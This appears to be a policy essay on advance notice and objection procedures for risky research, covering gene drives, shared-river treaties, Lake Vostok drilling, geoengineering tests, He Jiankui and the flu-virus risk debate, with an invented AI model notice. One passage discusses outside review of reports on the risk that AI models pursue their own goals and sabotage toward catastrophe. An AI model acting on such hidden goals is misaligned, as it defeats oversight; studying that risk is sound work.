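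Some gene drives die out or stay local, but others can spread from a handful of released animals to nearly every population of the species. Min, Smidler and colleagues (2017) warn in *Harnessing gene drive* that small groups of scientists may now be able to alter whole wild populations unilaterally. Najjar, Normandin and colleagues (2018) describe a precedent for unilateral action in *Driving towards ecotechnologies*. New Zealand refused in 1996 to import a virus that kills rabbits, an invasive pest there, and a group of farmers smuggled it in the following year.

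In 2016 Esvelt challenged his competitors to publish all their plans before doing the experiments, so that other scientists and the public could check and debate them. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Moralist Policing Gene Drives, a Technology That Messes with Evolution* (2016) reports that Fil Randazzo of the Gates Foundation, which funded Esvelt's work and a much larger project on malaria mosquitoes, doubted that putting every idea to "some kind of Web vote" was practical. Esvelt had asked for scrutiny rather than a vote, but Randazzo's doubt about the number of ideas still applies. Esvelt states in his slides *Editing Genomes Wisely* that his own group preregisters all its gene drive experiments.

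His best evidence that early notice improves a plan comes from a related project, Mice Against Ticks. It aims to reduce Lyme disease on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts, by making the local mice immune, so that fewer ticks pick up the infection from them. The team presented its options at public meetings in summer 2016, before starting any experiments (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019, *Mice Against Ticks*). Residents could choose whether the mice should resist Lyme disease, ticks or both, whether the added DNA should come only from the same species of mouse, and how the team should release the animals. The team ruled out a gene drive that could spread to the mainland, whatever the residents wanted.

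By a show of hands, people strongly favoured resistance to both. In later conversations, a smaller majority seemed to prefer using only mouse DNA if possible, which ruled out a CRISPR-based drive and meant the team would have to release many more mice. Residents also pointed out possible ecological effects the scientists had missed. The health boards later appointed a steering committee for each island, and Najjar and colleagues report that each committee includes a vocal sceptic, whose job is to make sure the scientists answer every concern. A notification agreement could also benefit from having a sceptic in this role.

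The evidence for the mouse DNA preference is weaker than it sounds. Najjar and colleagues call it the majority preference of the community, but Buchthal and colleagues acknowledge that the team took no show of hands on that question. The scientists also chose and explained the options themselves. Still, the change was real and came early enough to be easy to make. Because it came from people who would live with the mice rather than from rival laboratories, it is better evidence for consulting the people affected than for mutual notice among competitors.

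Few competitors followed, and Esvelt wrote in *How transparent should gene drive research be?* (2018) that preregistration was still "a rarity" in the field, because most gene drive scientists are understandably afraid of being scooped by a rival who uses their announced idea and publishes first. Esvelt argued that secrecy could lead to deaths. If a gene drive could prevent half of all malaria cases, and closed research had even a 1% chance of delaying approval by ten years, the expected result would be 10 million more cases and 25,000 more deaths. The arithmetic is sound, but the 1% is an assumption, and a public fight over an announced plan could also cause a delay.

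Each laboratory is rational to fear being scooped, even if everyone would be better off with openness. MIT Technology Review's *stop gene spills before they happen* quotes Esvelt's summary of how most scientists responded: "Okay, so long as everyone else is too." A mutual agreement might meet that condition, which one person's example can't. Esvelt's own idea was to make openness a condition of patent licences.

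The field did agree on narrower commitments. *Core commitments for field trials of gene drive organisms* (Long, Alphey and colleagues, 2020), which Esvelt co-wrote, calls for fair partnership and transparency among developers, regulators, outside experts and the communities where a release might take place. These commitments apply to field trials, so a laboratory could design, build and test a drive before they applied. By then the risk of being scooped has mostly passed, which may explain why so many developers could sign, but the design is also much harder to change.

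The more recent *Taking stock* compares gene drive research with principles agreed in 2017 and leaves open whether the field needs to do more on transparency and accountability. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), writing from a developer's perspective in *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, instead complain that permission for even small field trials has stalled. They blame long-running discussions that treat a confined trial like a full release. A notice can reduce that confusion by stating which step the objections should address and which later steps will get their own notices.

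### Review before the experiment

Smith and Sandbrink would attach the notice to preregistration. Many researchers already register their study plans in advance, mainly to show afterwards that they didn't adjust the analysis to fit the results. The organizations that run the websites storing these plans could ask everyone whether the work might be misused, ask for a proper hazard assessment in high-risk fields, and refer anyone who is unsure to an expert. Journals could then ask to see the assessment before publishing the paper, which would give researchers a reason to do it.

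The second part of the proposal uses registered reports, in which researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before doing the study. Other scientists review the plan, and if the journal accepts it, it guarantees to publish the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow their methods and interpret the results reasonably. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that when a plan looks risky, the editor should also send it to biosecurity experts during this review. These experts could recommend a safer way to do or report the work, or advise against doing it.

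This has two advantages over a bare notice. Researchers get a guaranteed publication in return, which is valuable to those who fear that a rival will finish first. Experts get to read a specific plan while it is still easy to change. In the horsepox case, the committee that reviewed the paper for possible misuse could only discuss whether to publish it, because the team had finished the experiment long before.

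But the journal has no power over the experiment, and researchers who dislike its advice can try another journal. The same happens with preprints, the early versions of papers that scientists post online. Smith and Sandbrink know of a paper that one preprint server rejected over public health concerns and another later posted. They suggest that when one server flags a paper, the others could agree not to post it until it has been peer reviewed. This agreement would need few members because there are only a handful of major servers. Journals could similarly tell one another when a biosecurity reviewer has advised against a plan.

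Publishing a detailed objection could encourage responsible debate, but the objection can itself be an information hazard, so Smith and Sandbrink leave open whether journals should publish such reviews. The safest default for an agreement is to keep the detailed argument confidential and share only that a reviewer found a serious problem with one part of the plan, and whether the researchers changed that part.

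### Keeping the notice from spreading the hazard

AI and biosecurity notices need different protection. The start date of an AI training run is commercially valuable but not dangerous, whereas a method for making a virus more infectious may be very dangerous despite having little commercial value. Confidentiality makes honest notices possible in both fields, but it also prevents critics from seeing whatever it hides from thieves and rivals.

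The simplest protection is a summary that states the aim, materials, expected result and risks but leaves out the methods. There is some evidence that would-be attackers use published methods. According to the RAND paper, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, began an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western scientific publications, and copied methods from leading journals. The programme never led to an attack. A critic who reads only a summary can question the purpose and suggest a safer substitute, but can't tell whether the safeguards will work or whether the experiment is easier to copy than the researchers think. Even a summary can reveal too much if the idea itself is dangerous.

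With tiered recipients, all members see the summary, a few named specialists at each organisation see the risk assessment, and perhaps three people see the methods. Readers with less access have to rely on those with more for the technical points. Three people who trained in the same field may make the same mistake, so at least one should come from outside it, and the notifier shouldn't choose any of them.

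A trusted intermediary can hold the full plan and decide who reads which parts. Medicine has working models for this, including the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which Smith and Sandbrink describe. It holds records from British doctors' surgeries, and it screens researchers and reviews their plans before giving them access. An intermediary for notices could pass on questions without revealing who asked them, which would make it easier for a small laboratory to criticise a large one. But critics can ask only about what the intermediary chooses to mention, so if one office reads every plan, no one else will catch the problems it overlooks.

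Intermediaries can also help guard against false claims of danger. Smith and Sandbrink worry that researchers with poor or invented data might cite security to avoid sharing it. A company might likewise falsely call a valuable training method hazardous to avoid disclosing it. Someone independent should see whatever the notifier withholds and check that the stated reason is the real one.

Finally, a sealed plan lets the notifier prove later that they had the idea by the date of the notice. The notifier runs the full plan through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the plan. The notifier sends the string to the other members, who record the date. If a rival later publishes the same idea, the notifier can reveal the plan, and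 anyone can check that it produces the recorded string. The file should include some random text, or a rival could guess the contents and test each guess by hashing it. Each notice should come with only one sealed plan, because a laboratory could otherwise seal a dozen speculative ideas and reveal whichever one turned out well.

Weisskopf's 1939 plan for delayed publication would have protected physicists in much the same way. A hash doesn't require a journal, but it only proves that the notifier had the idea first. It doesn't oblige anyone to give credit, and it won't stop a competitor from launching a product. It also hides everything from critics, so it is useful only alongside a summary or an intermediary.

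Registries of planned animal experiments also have to settle how long plans can stay secret. In interviews for *Animal Study Registries*, researchers in industry and universities feared the theft of their ideas and wanted confidentiality for as long as possible, but a registry is useful only if its entries are detailed and up to date. A mutual notification agreement has less room for compromise, because critics need the facts before the project starts. The risk assessment therefore has to be open by then, though the sealed parts of the notice can stay closed until publication.

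### A model notice

The company, project and figures below are invented. The notice identifies the weakest part of its risk estimate so that critics know where to begin, and it includes a cheaper alternative they can argue for.

| Heading | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Sender and date | Fernhill Enzymes, to all members, 1 February 2027 |
| Project | Fernhill will train an AI model on protein sequences to design enzymes that break down polyester for recycling. It will test the enzymes in closed tanks. |
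| Why a notice is due | The run will use about 3 × 10^23 operations on biological data. The agreement's threshold for such data is 10^23. |
| Purpose and alternative | The aim is cheaper recycling. Adapting an existing model would take a tenth of the computing, but Fernhill expects it to produce half as many useful designs. |
| Data | Public protein databases, without toxins or proteins from viruses that infect people, animals or crops. |
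| Main risk | The model might help a trained biologist to design a harmful protein. Fernhill puts the chance of substantial help at 1 in 500, and thinks that it could be as low as 1 in 5,000 or as high as 1 in 50. |
| Weakest point | The estimate relies on tests of two smaller models. Fernhill doesn't know whether leaving out hazardous data works as well at this size. |
| Safeguards | An outside evaluator will test the model halfway through. Fernhill will stop if it predicts the effects of toxins better than the smaller models did. |
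| Release | Customers will receive enzyme designs. Fernhill will not publish the model. |
| Withheld | The training method, for commercial reasons, and the list of excluded proteins, for safety. The agreement's intermediary holds both, and members have the hash of the full plan. |
| Questions for members | Is 1 in 500 too low? Would the existing model be good enough? |
| Replies and start | Replies by 15 March 2027. Training will start no earlier than 1 April. |
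| A new notice will follow if | Fernhill adds any excluded data, doubles the computing, decides to publish the model, or plans to put the enzyme genes into an organism for use outside the laboratory. |

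## Collecting objections before the project starts

Fernhill's notice ends with a date for replies and a later date for the start. Between those dates, the other members have to find someone who can judge the plan, ask for whatever the notice left out, and write an objection that Fernhill will take seriously. If the agreement leaves all this to goodwill, Fernhill will probably get few serious objections. Diplomats have already worked out rules for this process when one country plans a dam or canal on a river it shares with others.

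### The procedure for shared rivers

The fullest version of this procedure is in the *UN Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), which came into force in 2014. The duty to give notice is much older. The UN Watercourses Convention commentary *Article 12* cites many treaties and court decisions that recognize it, starting with an 1866 addition to the border treaties between France and Spain. In 1957 a tribunal applied the 1866 text to a French plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees, and ruled that France had to consult Spain in good faith but did not need its consent.

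Under the convention, a state whose plan may do significant harm to its neighbours has to notify them before it starts the work or permits anyone else to. It must send them the technical data it has, along with any environmental assessment. The neighbours get six months to study the plan, and a neighbour that finds this especially difficult can ask for six more. During this time the planning state has to supply further data on request and may not start without the neighbours' consent.

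A neighbour that objects must attach a documented explanation of why the plan would cause significant harm or take an unfair share of the river. The two states must then consult and, if necessary, negotiate. If the neighbour requests a delay when it objects, the planner must wait another six months while they talk. After that the planner may go ahead, although it still has a general duty to prevent significant harm. The neighbour can therefore force talks and a delay, but it can't veto the project. In the model of five actors, a veto blocked more than half of the good projects.

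If nobody replies in time, the planner may start the project, but only as described in the notice and the data it sent. Neighbours have a reason to respond, because one that ignored the notice and later claims compensation may get less. The planner can deduct from the compensation what it spent after the deadline and would not have spent if the neighbour had objected in time.

A state that suspects a neighbour of planning something harmful can also ask for a notice, giving its grounds in writing. If the neighbour thinks it doesn't owe one, it has to explain why in writing, and the first state can then insist on consultation and a six-month wait. In AI, the grounds might be a large electricity contract or a sudden round of hiring. A separate rule lets a state start immediately if public health, public safety or an equally important interest makes the work extremely urgent, but the state has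 to declare the urgency formally, send the data and consult afterwards if asked. A laboratory making a vaccine during an outbreak might meet this test, but a company trying to launch before its rival would not.

### Fernhill's notice on the clock

Six months is a short time for a dam project, but not for an AI project. If Fernhill used the convention's periods and every period ran to its limit, the company would wait eighteen months. The last column below uses shorter periods: six weeks for replies, two more weeks for a member with a special difficulty, and four weeks for consultation.

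| Step | Convention's periods | Fernhill's periods |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill sends the notice | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 |
| Replies are due | 1 August 2027 | 15 March 2027 |
| Replies are due after an extension | 1 February 2028 | 29 March 2027 |
| The wait for consultation ends | 1 August 2028 | 26 April 2027 |

Suppose on 8 February a member called Kestrel asks for the results of the tests on the two smaller models, and Fernhill sends them four days later. On 10 March Kestrel asks for the extension, because only one of its employees understands toxins well enough to judge the results. The other members have not replied by 15 March. On 26 March Kestrel objects. It has trained a similar model without toxin data and found that the model inferred much of the missing information from data on harmless relatives of the toxins. Kestrel thinks testing Fernhill's model halfway through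 training is too late, and it asks for a standstill.

Fernhill cannot start on 1 April as planned. The two companies' specialists talk, and on 23 April Fernhill sends every member a written answer. Fernhill will add a test a quarter of the way through training and stop if the model shows the ability Kestrel described. It also explains why it will not use the existing model instead. Training starts on 26 April, 25 days late. If the companies still disagreed about the size of the risk, the agreement would need a rule for conflicting assessments.

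A member can avoid most of the delay by sending its notice earlier. If Fernhill had sent its notice in December, while it was still reserving computers, the whole exchange would have finished before 1 April. Members should therefore give notice early, although an early notice is vaguer and a company that hasn't settled its plan will have less data to send.

The reply period should also pause while critics wait for information they have asked for. Otherwise a notifier can use up the period by answering slowly. The convention requires cooperation but doesn't pause the period, so this would be a useful addition for a process that lasts only six weeks.

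### Lake Vostok and the duty to answer

The convention requires an objector to give reasons in writing but doesn't require the planner to answer them in writing. The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty does require a written answer. Under the protocol, a country planning an activity with more than a minor or passing effect must circulate a draft evaluation and allow 90 days for comments. The treaty's environmental committee then discusses the draft at its yearly meeting, though this can't delay a decision for more than 15 months. The country decides for itself whether to go ahead, but its final evaluation must address the comments and reach other countries at least 60 days before the work starts.

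Russia went through this procedure before drilling into Lake Vostok, which has lain under almost four kilometres of ice for millions of years and may contain unknown life. The borehole held about 65 cubic metres of kerosene and Freon to keep the ice from squeezing it shut, and other scientists feared the fluid would pollute the lake. In 1998 an international committee of Antarctic scientists recommended that Russia stop at a safe depth until it had a cleaner method. Russia stopped about 130 metres above the water.

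A team from two institutes in St Petersburg designed the new method. The drillers would keep the fluid's pressure slightly below the lake's. When the drill broke through, lake water would rise into the hole, push the fluid upwards and freeze, and the team would return the next summer to drill out the new ice as a sample. No instrument would have to enter the lake. Russia presented a draft evaluation in 2002 and a revised one in 2003, and the environmental committee replied with six criticisms. The Russian Antarctic Expedition's *Water Sampling of the Subglacial Lake Vostok* (2010) reprints the criticisms with Russia's answers, which took seven years. Five of the six criticisms are specific.

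| Criticism in 2003 | Russia's answer in 2010 | What happened in February 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information about the special drilling fluid | It is an inert silicone oil that will separate the kerosene from the lake | The team had no time to add it |
| Poor treatment of alternatives | Drilling with hot water would take several megawatts and boil the lake's microbes | The team used the original borehole |
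| Gaps in knowledge about the boundary between ice and water | Studies of the ice have largely filled them, but only entry can give the final answer | The drill met water near the predicted depth |
| Risk of spilling fluid into the lake | Baseless, since the fluid is lighter than water and doesn't mix with it | The team maintains that none went down into the lake |
| No plan for accidents | An early breakthrough without the silicone oil would pollute only a thin layer in the borehole | Water rose 592.6 metres instead of 30 to 40 |

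The last column comes mostly from *Technological aspects of the final phase of drilling borehole 5G* (2014), by Lukin and Vasiliev, who led the work. The last aircraft of the season was due to leave on 6 February. Switching to a gentler thermal drill and adding the silicone oil would have taken at least two or three days, so the team kept using the ordinary drill and broke through on 5 February. Lukin and Vasiliev think the water rose so far because the pressure cracked the ice beside the borehole and much of the fluid escaped into the crack.

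Physics Today's *Russians enter Lake Vostok again* (2015) reports that the samples were contaminated because the team pulled the drill out too quickly and lake water mixed with drilling fluid. In 2013 the Russian scientists announced that they had found an unknown bacterium, and The Scientist describes how they had to defend the finding against suspicion that the bacterium came from kerosene in the drilling fluid. The team entered the lake again in January 2015.

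Of the objections, the 1998 recommendation had the most effect, because it stopped the drill and led Russia to pay for a new method. The 2003 criticisms led to more data and a better-argued document, but the method changed little. Russia's best new evidence came by chance in 2003, when a Danish-led team in Greenland, using a similar fluid at reduced pressure, hit water under the ice. The water rose and froze as the Russians had predicted, and only its top ten centimetres were polluted.

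Russia also went on drilling before it had answered the questions about its plan. At the same 2003 meeting that criticised the plan, it presented a shorter assessment for another 50 metres of drilling (Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, *Final Report of XXVI ATCM*, 2003). It had a respectable reason, since some of the questions could be answered only with deeper ice. But the extra drilling brought the drill closer to the lake under a lighter procedure, and each season made it harder to imagine abandoning the hole. An agreement that allows preliminary work during the standstill should state how far that work may go.

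The final 60 days, when other countries could read the evaluation, came too late to affect Russia's decision. According to a Russian paper for the 2011 Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, the national authority issued the drilling permit on 23 November 2010, a week before Russia circulated the final evaluation in English. Campaigners had expected this. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition's *Appeal to the Duma on Lake Vostok, Antarctica* (2008) called the project profoundly misguided but conceded that Russia didn't have to accept the advice it received.

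No one else directly considered whether Russia should drill, either. An expert committee of the US National Academies studied the exploration of such lakes in 2007 and found no clear standards for keeping them clean, but it didn't debate whether existing plans should proceed.

The written answers were still useful, because anyone can now check which of them were overconfident. The procedure had a gap, though. Russia had offered the silicone oil in reply to one of the six criticisms, but the team dropped it to catch a plane and did not have to tell the critics. Russia had discussed what would happen without the oil, but only as a possible accident, not as a choice. Under the river convention, a planner that receives no objection must keep to the plan in its notice. An agreement should apply the same rule to promises made in answer to objections, so that a planner that drops one must give a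 new notice and wait through a short new standstill.

### Who may object

A state planning a project on a shared river notifies only the states that the project might harm. Parties to a mutual notification agreement instead notify those who could do the same project. These recipients are more likely to understand the project, but they aren't necessarily the ones it would affect.

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) shows how much this matters. The chemist Frank Keutsch and the physicist David Keith wanted to release a small amount of fine particles from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how they behaved. The results would have helped to predict the effects of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Harvard set up an external advisory committee in 2019, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update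 on SCoPEx*.

The first flight, planned for June 2021 over northern Sweden, would only have tested the balloon's propellers, winch and electronics, and would have released nothing. The Keutsch Group asked the committee to decide by 15 February, provided the team supplied the necessary documents in time, and promised not to fly without the committee's formal approval. The group also noted that scientists and companies had launched more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019. It had begun to contact Swedish scientists, but in describing these preparations the group didn't mention the Saami, the region's indigenous people.

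The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, written with Swedish environmental organisations, demanded that the committee cancel the flight because the technology it served could have catastrophic consequences. The committee then recommended suspending the flight until the public in Sweden, including indigenous people, had given its views. MIT Climate's *Geoengineering researchers have halted plans for a balloon launch in Sweden* (2021) calls the recommendation unexpected. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the test, and the researchers supported the suspension. The Harvard Crimson reported that the committee had postponed the project to 2022. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without ever flying the balloon.

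The Saami Council objected to where the research was leading and did not dispute anyone's estimate of the danger from the propeller-driven balloon itself. A river-style rule that accepts only objections about harm from the notified project would have excluded its letter. Yet a programme is often harder to stop after its first step, so there is a case for hearing such objections once, at the start of the programme, and limiting later notices to the step in question. Harvard instead had the technical review ready first and began broad consultation only after choosing a launch site.

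An agreement could therefore let anyone object if they give reasons, while reserving the right to a standstill for members and people whom the project could directly affect. An intermediary can pass on outsiders' objections and leave out duplicates. If the notice is confidential, outsiders can't object because they won't have heard of the project, so the agreement could name representatives in advance, such as a public health official or a member of a local council, and let them read the notice under the same rules as its other readers.

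By contrast, researchers from the University of Washington kept quiet about their plans for a test in Alameda, California, partly for fear of protests. In April 2024 they began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier to see whether their machine could make droplets of the right size to brighten clouds. City officials said they had learned of the test from the press, and in May they told the researchers to stop. The city's consultants found no measurable health risk to the surrounding community, but in June the city council voted unanimously against letting the work resume.

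Two cases can't settle whether it is better to announce a project early or start it quietly. Neither team completed its experiment, but the Alameda machine at least ran for a few weeks, so a scientist might reasonably prefer the quiet approach. But the Alameda researchers had a good answer on safety, and by the time the council heard it, people were already arguing about why nobody had asked. An agreement that is meant to persuade people to give early notice has to offer some assurance that a project can go ahead if the team answers the objections. The SCoPEx team, for example, had no date after which it could proceed.

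### When the people who know say nothing in public

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to protect them from HIV. The edits could have harmed the girls, who could also pass them on to their children. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

Several scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, knew by 2016 that he hoped to carry it out and advised him to get ethical approval. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, learned in early 2018 that He was going ahead and told him strongly that it was a bad idea. Mark DeWitt at Berkeley also advised against it. In April 2018 He told Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, that a woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. Mello replied that He was risking the child's health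 and asked not to be told any more. None of them raised the alarm publicly. Stanford investigated its researchers and cleared them, noting that they had expressed serious concerns to He.

He Jiankui received objections from very good critics, but they came one at a time, in private conversations and emails, so he could treat each as one person's opinion. Each critic could assume that a Chinese ethics committee was handling the matter, or that someone closer to He would act. Scientists also normally keep a colleague's unpublished plans confidential, and it wasn't clear whom the critics should have told.

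Robert Pollack's telephone call to Paul Berg in 1971 was just as informal, and it worked because Berg was willing to change his mind. A procedure also has to work when the notifier is unwilling to do so. At a minimum, the notice should go to several people who know that the others have it and can read one another's replies. If He's four critics had seen one another's objections, they would have had much more reason to act together. The agreement should also say what recipients may do if the notifier starts during the standstill, including whom they may inform outside the group, so that a worried critic doesn't have to choose between keeping the notifier's confidence and calling a newspaper.

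A similar rule should apply to silence. A notifier may treat it as permission to start, as in agreements on shared rivers, but shouldn't be allowed to claim that the other members approved. Recipients can reply in one line that they have read the notice and have no objection, or that they haven't had time to judge it. Either reply is more useful than silence, and the second shows everyone that the plan has had less scrutiny than the list of recipients suggests.

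### Choosing the critics and opening the files

Under the river convention, every notified state picks its own experts. In most research reviews, the institution whose project is under review chooses the reviewers, as Harvard did with SCoPEx. This is convenient, and the reviewers may be excellent, but a reviewer who hopes to be invited again has a reason to soften their criticism. Members could instead draw reviewers from a standing list they have all approved, and the notifier could remove one or two direct competitors.

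The best examples of outside access in AI come from Anthropic, which has let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, review several of its risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on goals of their own and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by staff who had not written it and one by METR.

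METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without its planned redactions, as well as other material. METR could follow up on the arguments, and it agreed with the overall assessment. With any confidential notice, readers of the public version can't tell whether a redaction protects a real secret or hides a weak argument. A simple solution is to have someone read both versions and tell them.

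The next round shows how a review can affect a document. METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence clearly presented on the whole but thought more analysis would improve it in places. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR reviewed that too and posted both reviews on 12 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. The exchange took about a month, which suggests a reply period of four to six weeks is realistic for one well-prepared reviewer with good access.

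In May METR did the same for another report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR again wrote two reviews, one of the section as Anthropic first sent it and one that took account of planned changes. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first. An agreement should likewise have critics publish their views of both the original plan and the corrected one. If they publish only the second, a notifier that fixes its mistakes looks as though it never made any, and other members don't learn where such plans tend to go wrong.

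But these reviews can't replace replies to a notice, because they came after the decision. Anthropic's customers were already using Opus 4 and 4.1 when the pilot report appeared, and the company had released Opus 4.6 before METR finished its first review. METR could improve the argument that the model was safe, but it was too late to question whether to train it. Anthropic also chose the reviewer and the terms. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised would have even closer access, but each would again look at only one company.

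In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that its assessment would also hold for future models within a stated scope, which could make earlier review possible. If outside critics accept such an argument, a company can issue a brief notice for each new model within that scope, and critics can save their time for the first model outside it. They would need to check the scope carefully, since the company has an interest in defining it broadly.

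Critics of a planned project also need different material, because they have forecasts to assess rather than a finished model to test. They should see how the notifier's earlier forecasts turned out. Fernhill, for example, should share its test results for both smaller models and what it predicted before running the tests. This probably reveals less about its commercial plans than the training method would, and it is more useful for judging whether to trust the figure of 1 in 500.

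### Real and appointed dissenters

If nobody objects, the members could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the project. This guarantees criticism without anyone having to offend a colleague, but there is fairly good experimental evidence that it works less well than real disagreement.

In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one person truly disagreed with groups in which someone was openly assigned to play devil's advocate and made the same arguments. People who faced the real dissenter came up with more original ideas. In a related experiment, the devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of further reasons for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt that listening had been enough. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues studied which articles groups chose to read before making a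 business decision. Groups usually prefer articles that support their view, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than an appointed critic did.

Dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong, so people who are unsure of an objection still have reason to raise it. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and others asked 135 groups of three people to choose the best of four job candidates. The information was divided among the members so that everyone's first impression was misleading. Groups that began by agreeing on the same wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even when no member had started with the right answer, apparently because they discussed the evidence for longer and more thoroughly.

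The tasks in these experiments were short and had little at stake, and the participants were often students. The first experiments counted ideas instead of measuring whether decisions improved. Having a devil's advocate is also better than having none. When Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in 1990, people who had heard a devil's advocate tended to make better decisions than people who had only received an expert's recommendation.

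Members of an agreement should look for people who already disagree with a project before assigning someone to argue against it. The intermediary can ask every member for a short private estimate of the risk as soon as the notice arrives, then invite whoever is most worried to examine the plan in detail. Members shouldn't see one another's estimates until all of them have replied, because people who hear the majority view first tend to move towards it. After the deadline, every member should see everything submitted. In the Fernhill example, this would have revealed Kestrel's experience with its own model in the first week instead of the eighth.

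## Deciding what to do when risk assessments conflict

Fernhill and Kestrel got past their disagreement by adding a test. The scientists who argued about engineered flu viruses in 2014 and 2015 found no similar step they could agree on. They were experts who published in the same journal and worked partly from the same accident records, yet their estimates of the yearly chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic differed by a factor of about 40 million.

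### Two estimates of one risk

The dispute was about experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, which had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and roughly calculated the risk.

Lipsitch and Inglesby began with accident records from American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Laboratories working at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or a chance of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In models, the chance that such an infection would spread out of control ranged from 5% to 60%. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the two and estimated that a laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting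 a pandemic each year. They assumed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The average death toll would then be between 2,000 and 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 that these figures ignored the precautions in his Rotterdam laboratory. He used the same records but counted only viral infections, and found none in about 70,000 person-years. He then lowered his risk estimate further for each precaution. He expected that, with ten people working in the laboratory, an infection that spread to others would occur far less often than once in 33 billion years.

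The table converts both calculations to the risk per laboratory-year.

| Factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected, judging by past records | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 7,000 | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | No reduction | 10 times lower | 10 times |
| Vaccination | No reduction | 65% lower | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No reduction | 80% lower | 5 times |
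| The infection spreads, before precautions | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | None |
| Treated workers give off less virus | No reduction | 100 times lower | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No reduction | 100 times lower | 100 times |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | No reduction | 2 times lower | 2 times |
| **Pandemic or onward spread, per year** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |

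Most of the gap comes from three round numbers, a factor of 10 for better containment and two factors of 100. Without these factors, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. Fouchier said openly that he had assumed the factor of 10. He based one factor of 100 on quarantine, reasoning that an isolated worker would expose at most one other person, a partner at home, instead of about 100 contacts.

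Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the 10 arbitrary. They thought drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Their best objection was that drugs and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed and is as likely to spread as one in an unprotected person. Even if we use the low end of the range and assume the virus is half as contagious in people, the chance of spread is at least 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.25%. That is 1,000 times Fouchier's lowest figure, and better quarantine for the other nine infections would not reduce it.

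There is some evidence that infections go unnoticed. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review in which most laboratory infections had no identified direct cause. They also point to three accidents at the CDC in 2014, in which staff moved dangerous material they believed was harmless out of high-containment laboratories. In such an accident, the first person exposed may work in another building and be unvaccinated. Fouchier later replied that none of the CDC accidents infected anyone.

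They also found a statistical mistake. Fouchier took zero infections in 70,000 person-years to mean that the risk was below 1 in 70,000. But a risk three times as high would still produce no infections about 5% of the time, so the usual 95% upper limit is 3 in 70,000. Some of the workers in the original records were already vaccinated or treated, so reducing the risk for vaccines and drugs partly counts the same protection twice.

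Fouchier was also right that the older records came mostly from ordinary laboratories, and that a death rate of 60% is a worst case based on patients ill enough to be tested. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* confirms that none of the 11 laboratory infections reported in the United States from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else, though none involved a virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby also mistakenly give 2 million deaths for their mildest pandemic. Their own factors multiply to about 17 million, which is roughly the figure needed to produce their expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year.

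Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this undermines the reason for doing the experiments, which is to learn which mutations make bird flu dangerous to humans. If a quarter of ferret-adapted viruses are dangerous to people, the risk is a quarter of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. They still consider that risk very high, but health officials who use the mutations as a warning sign will be wrong three times out of four. A notifier should have to use the same assumptions to estimate a project's risks and its benefits.

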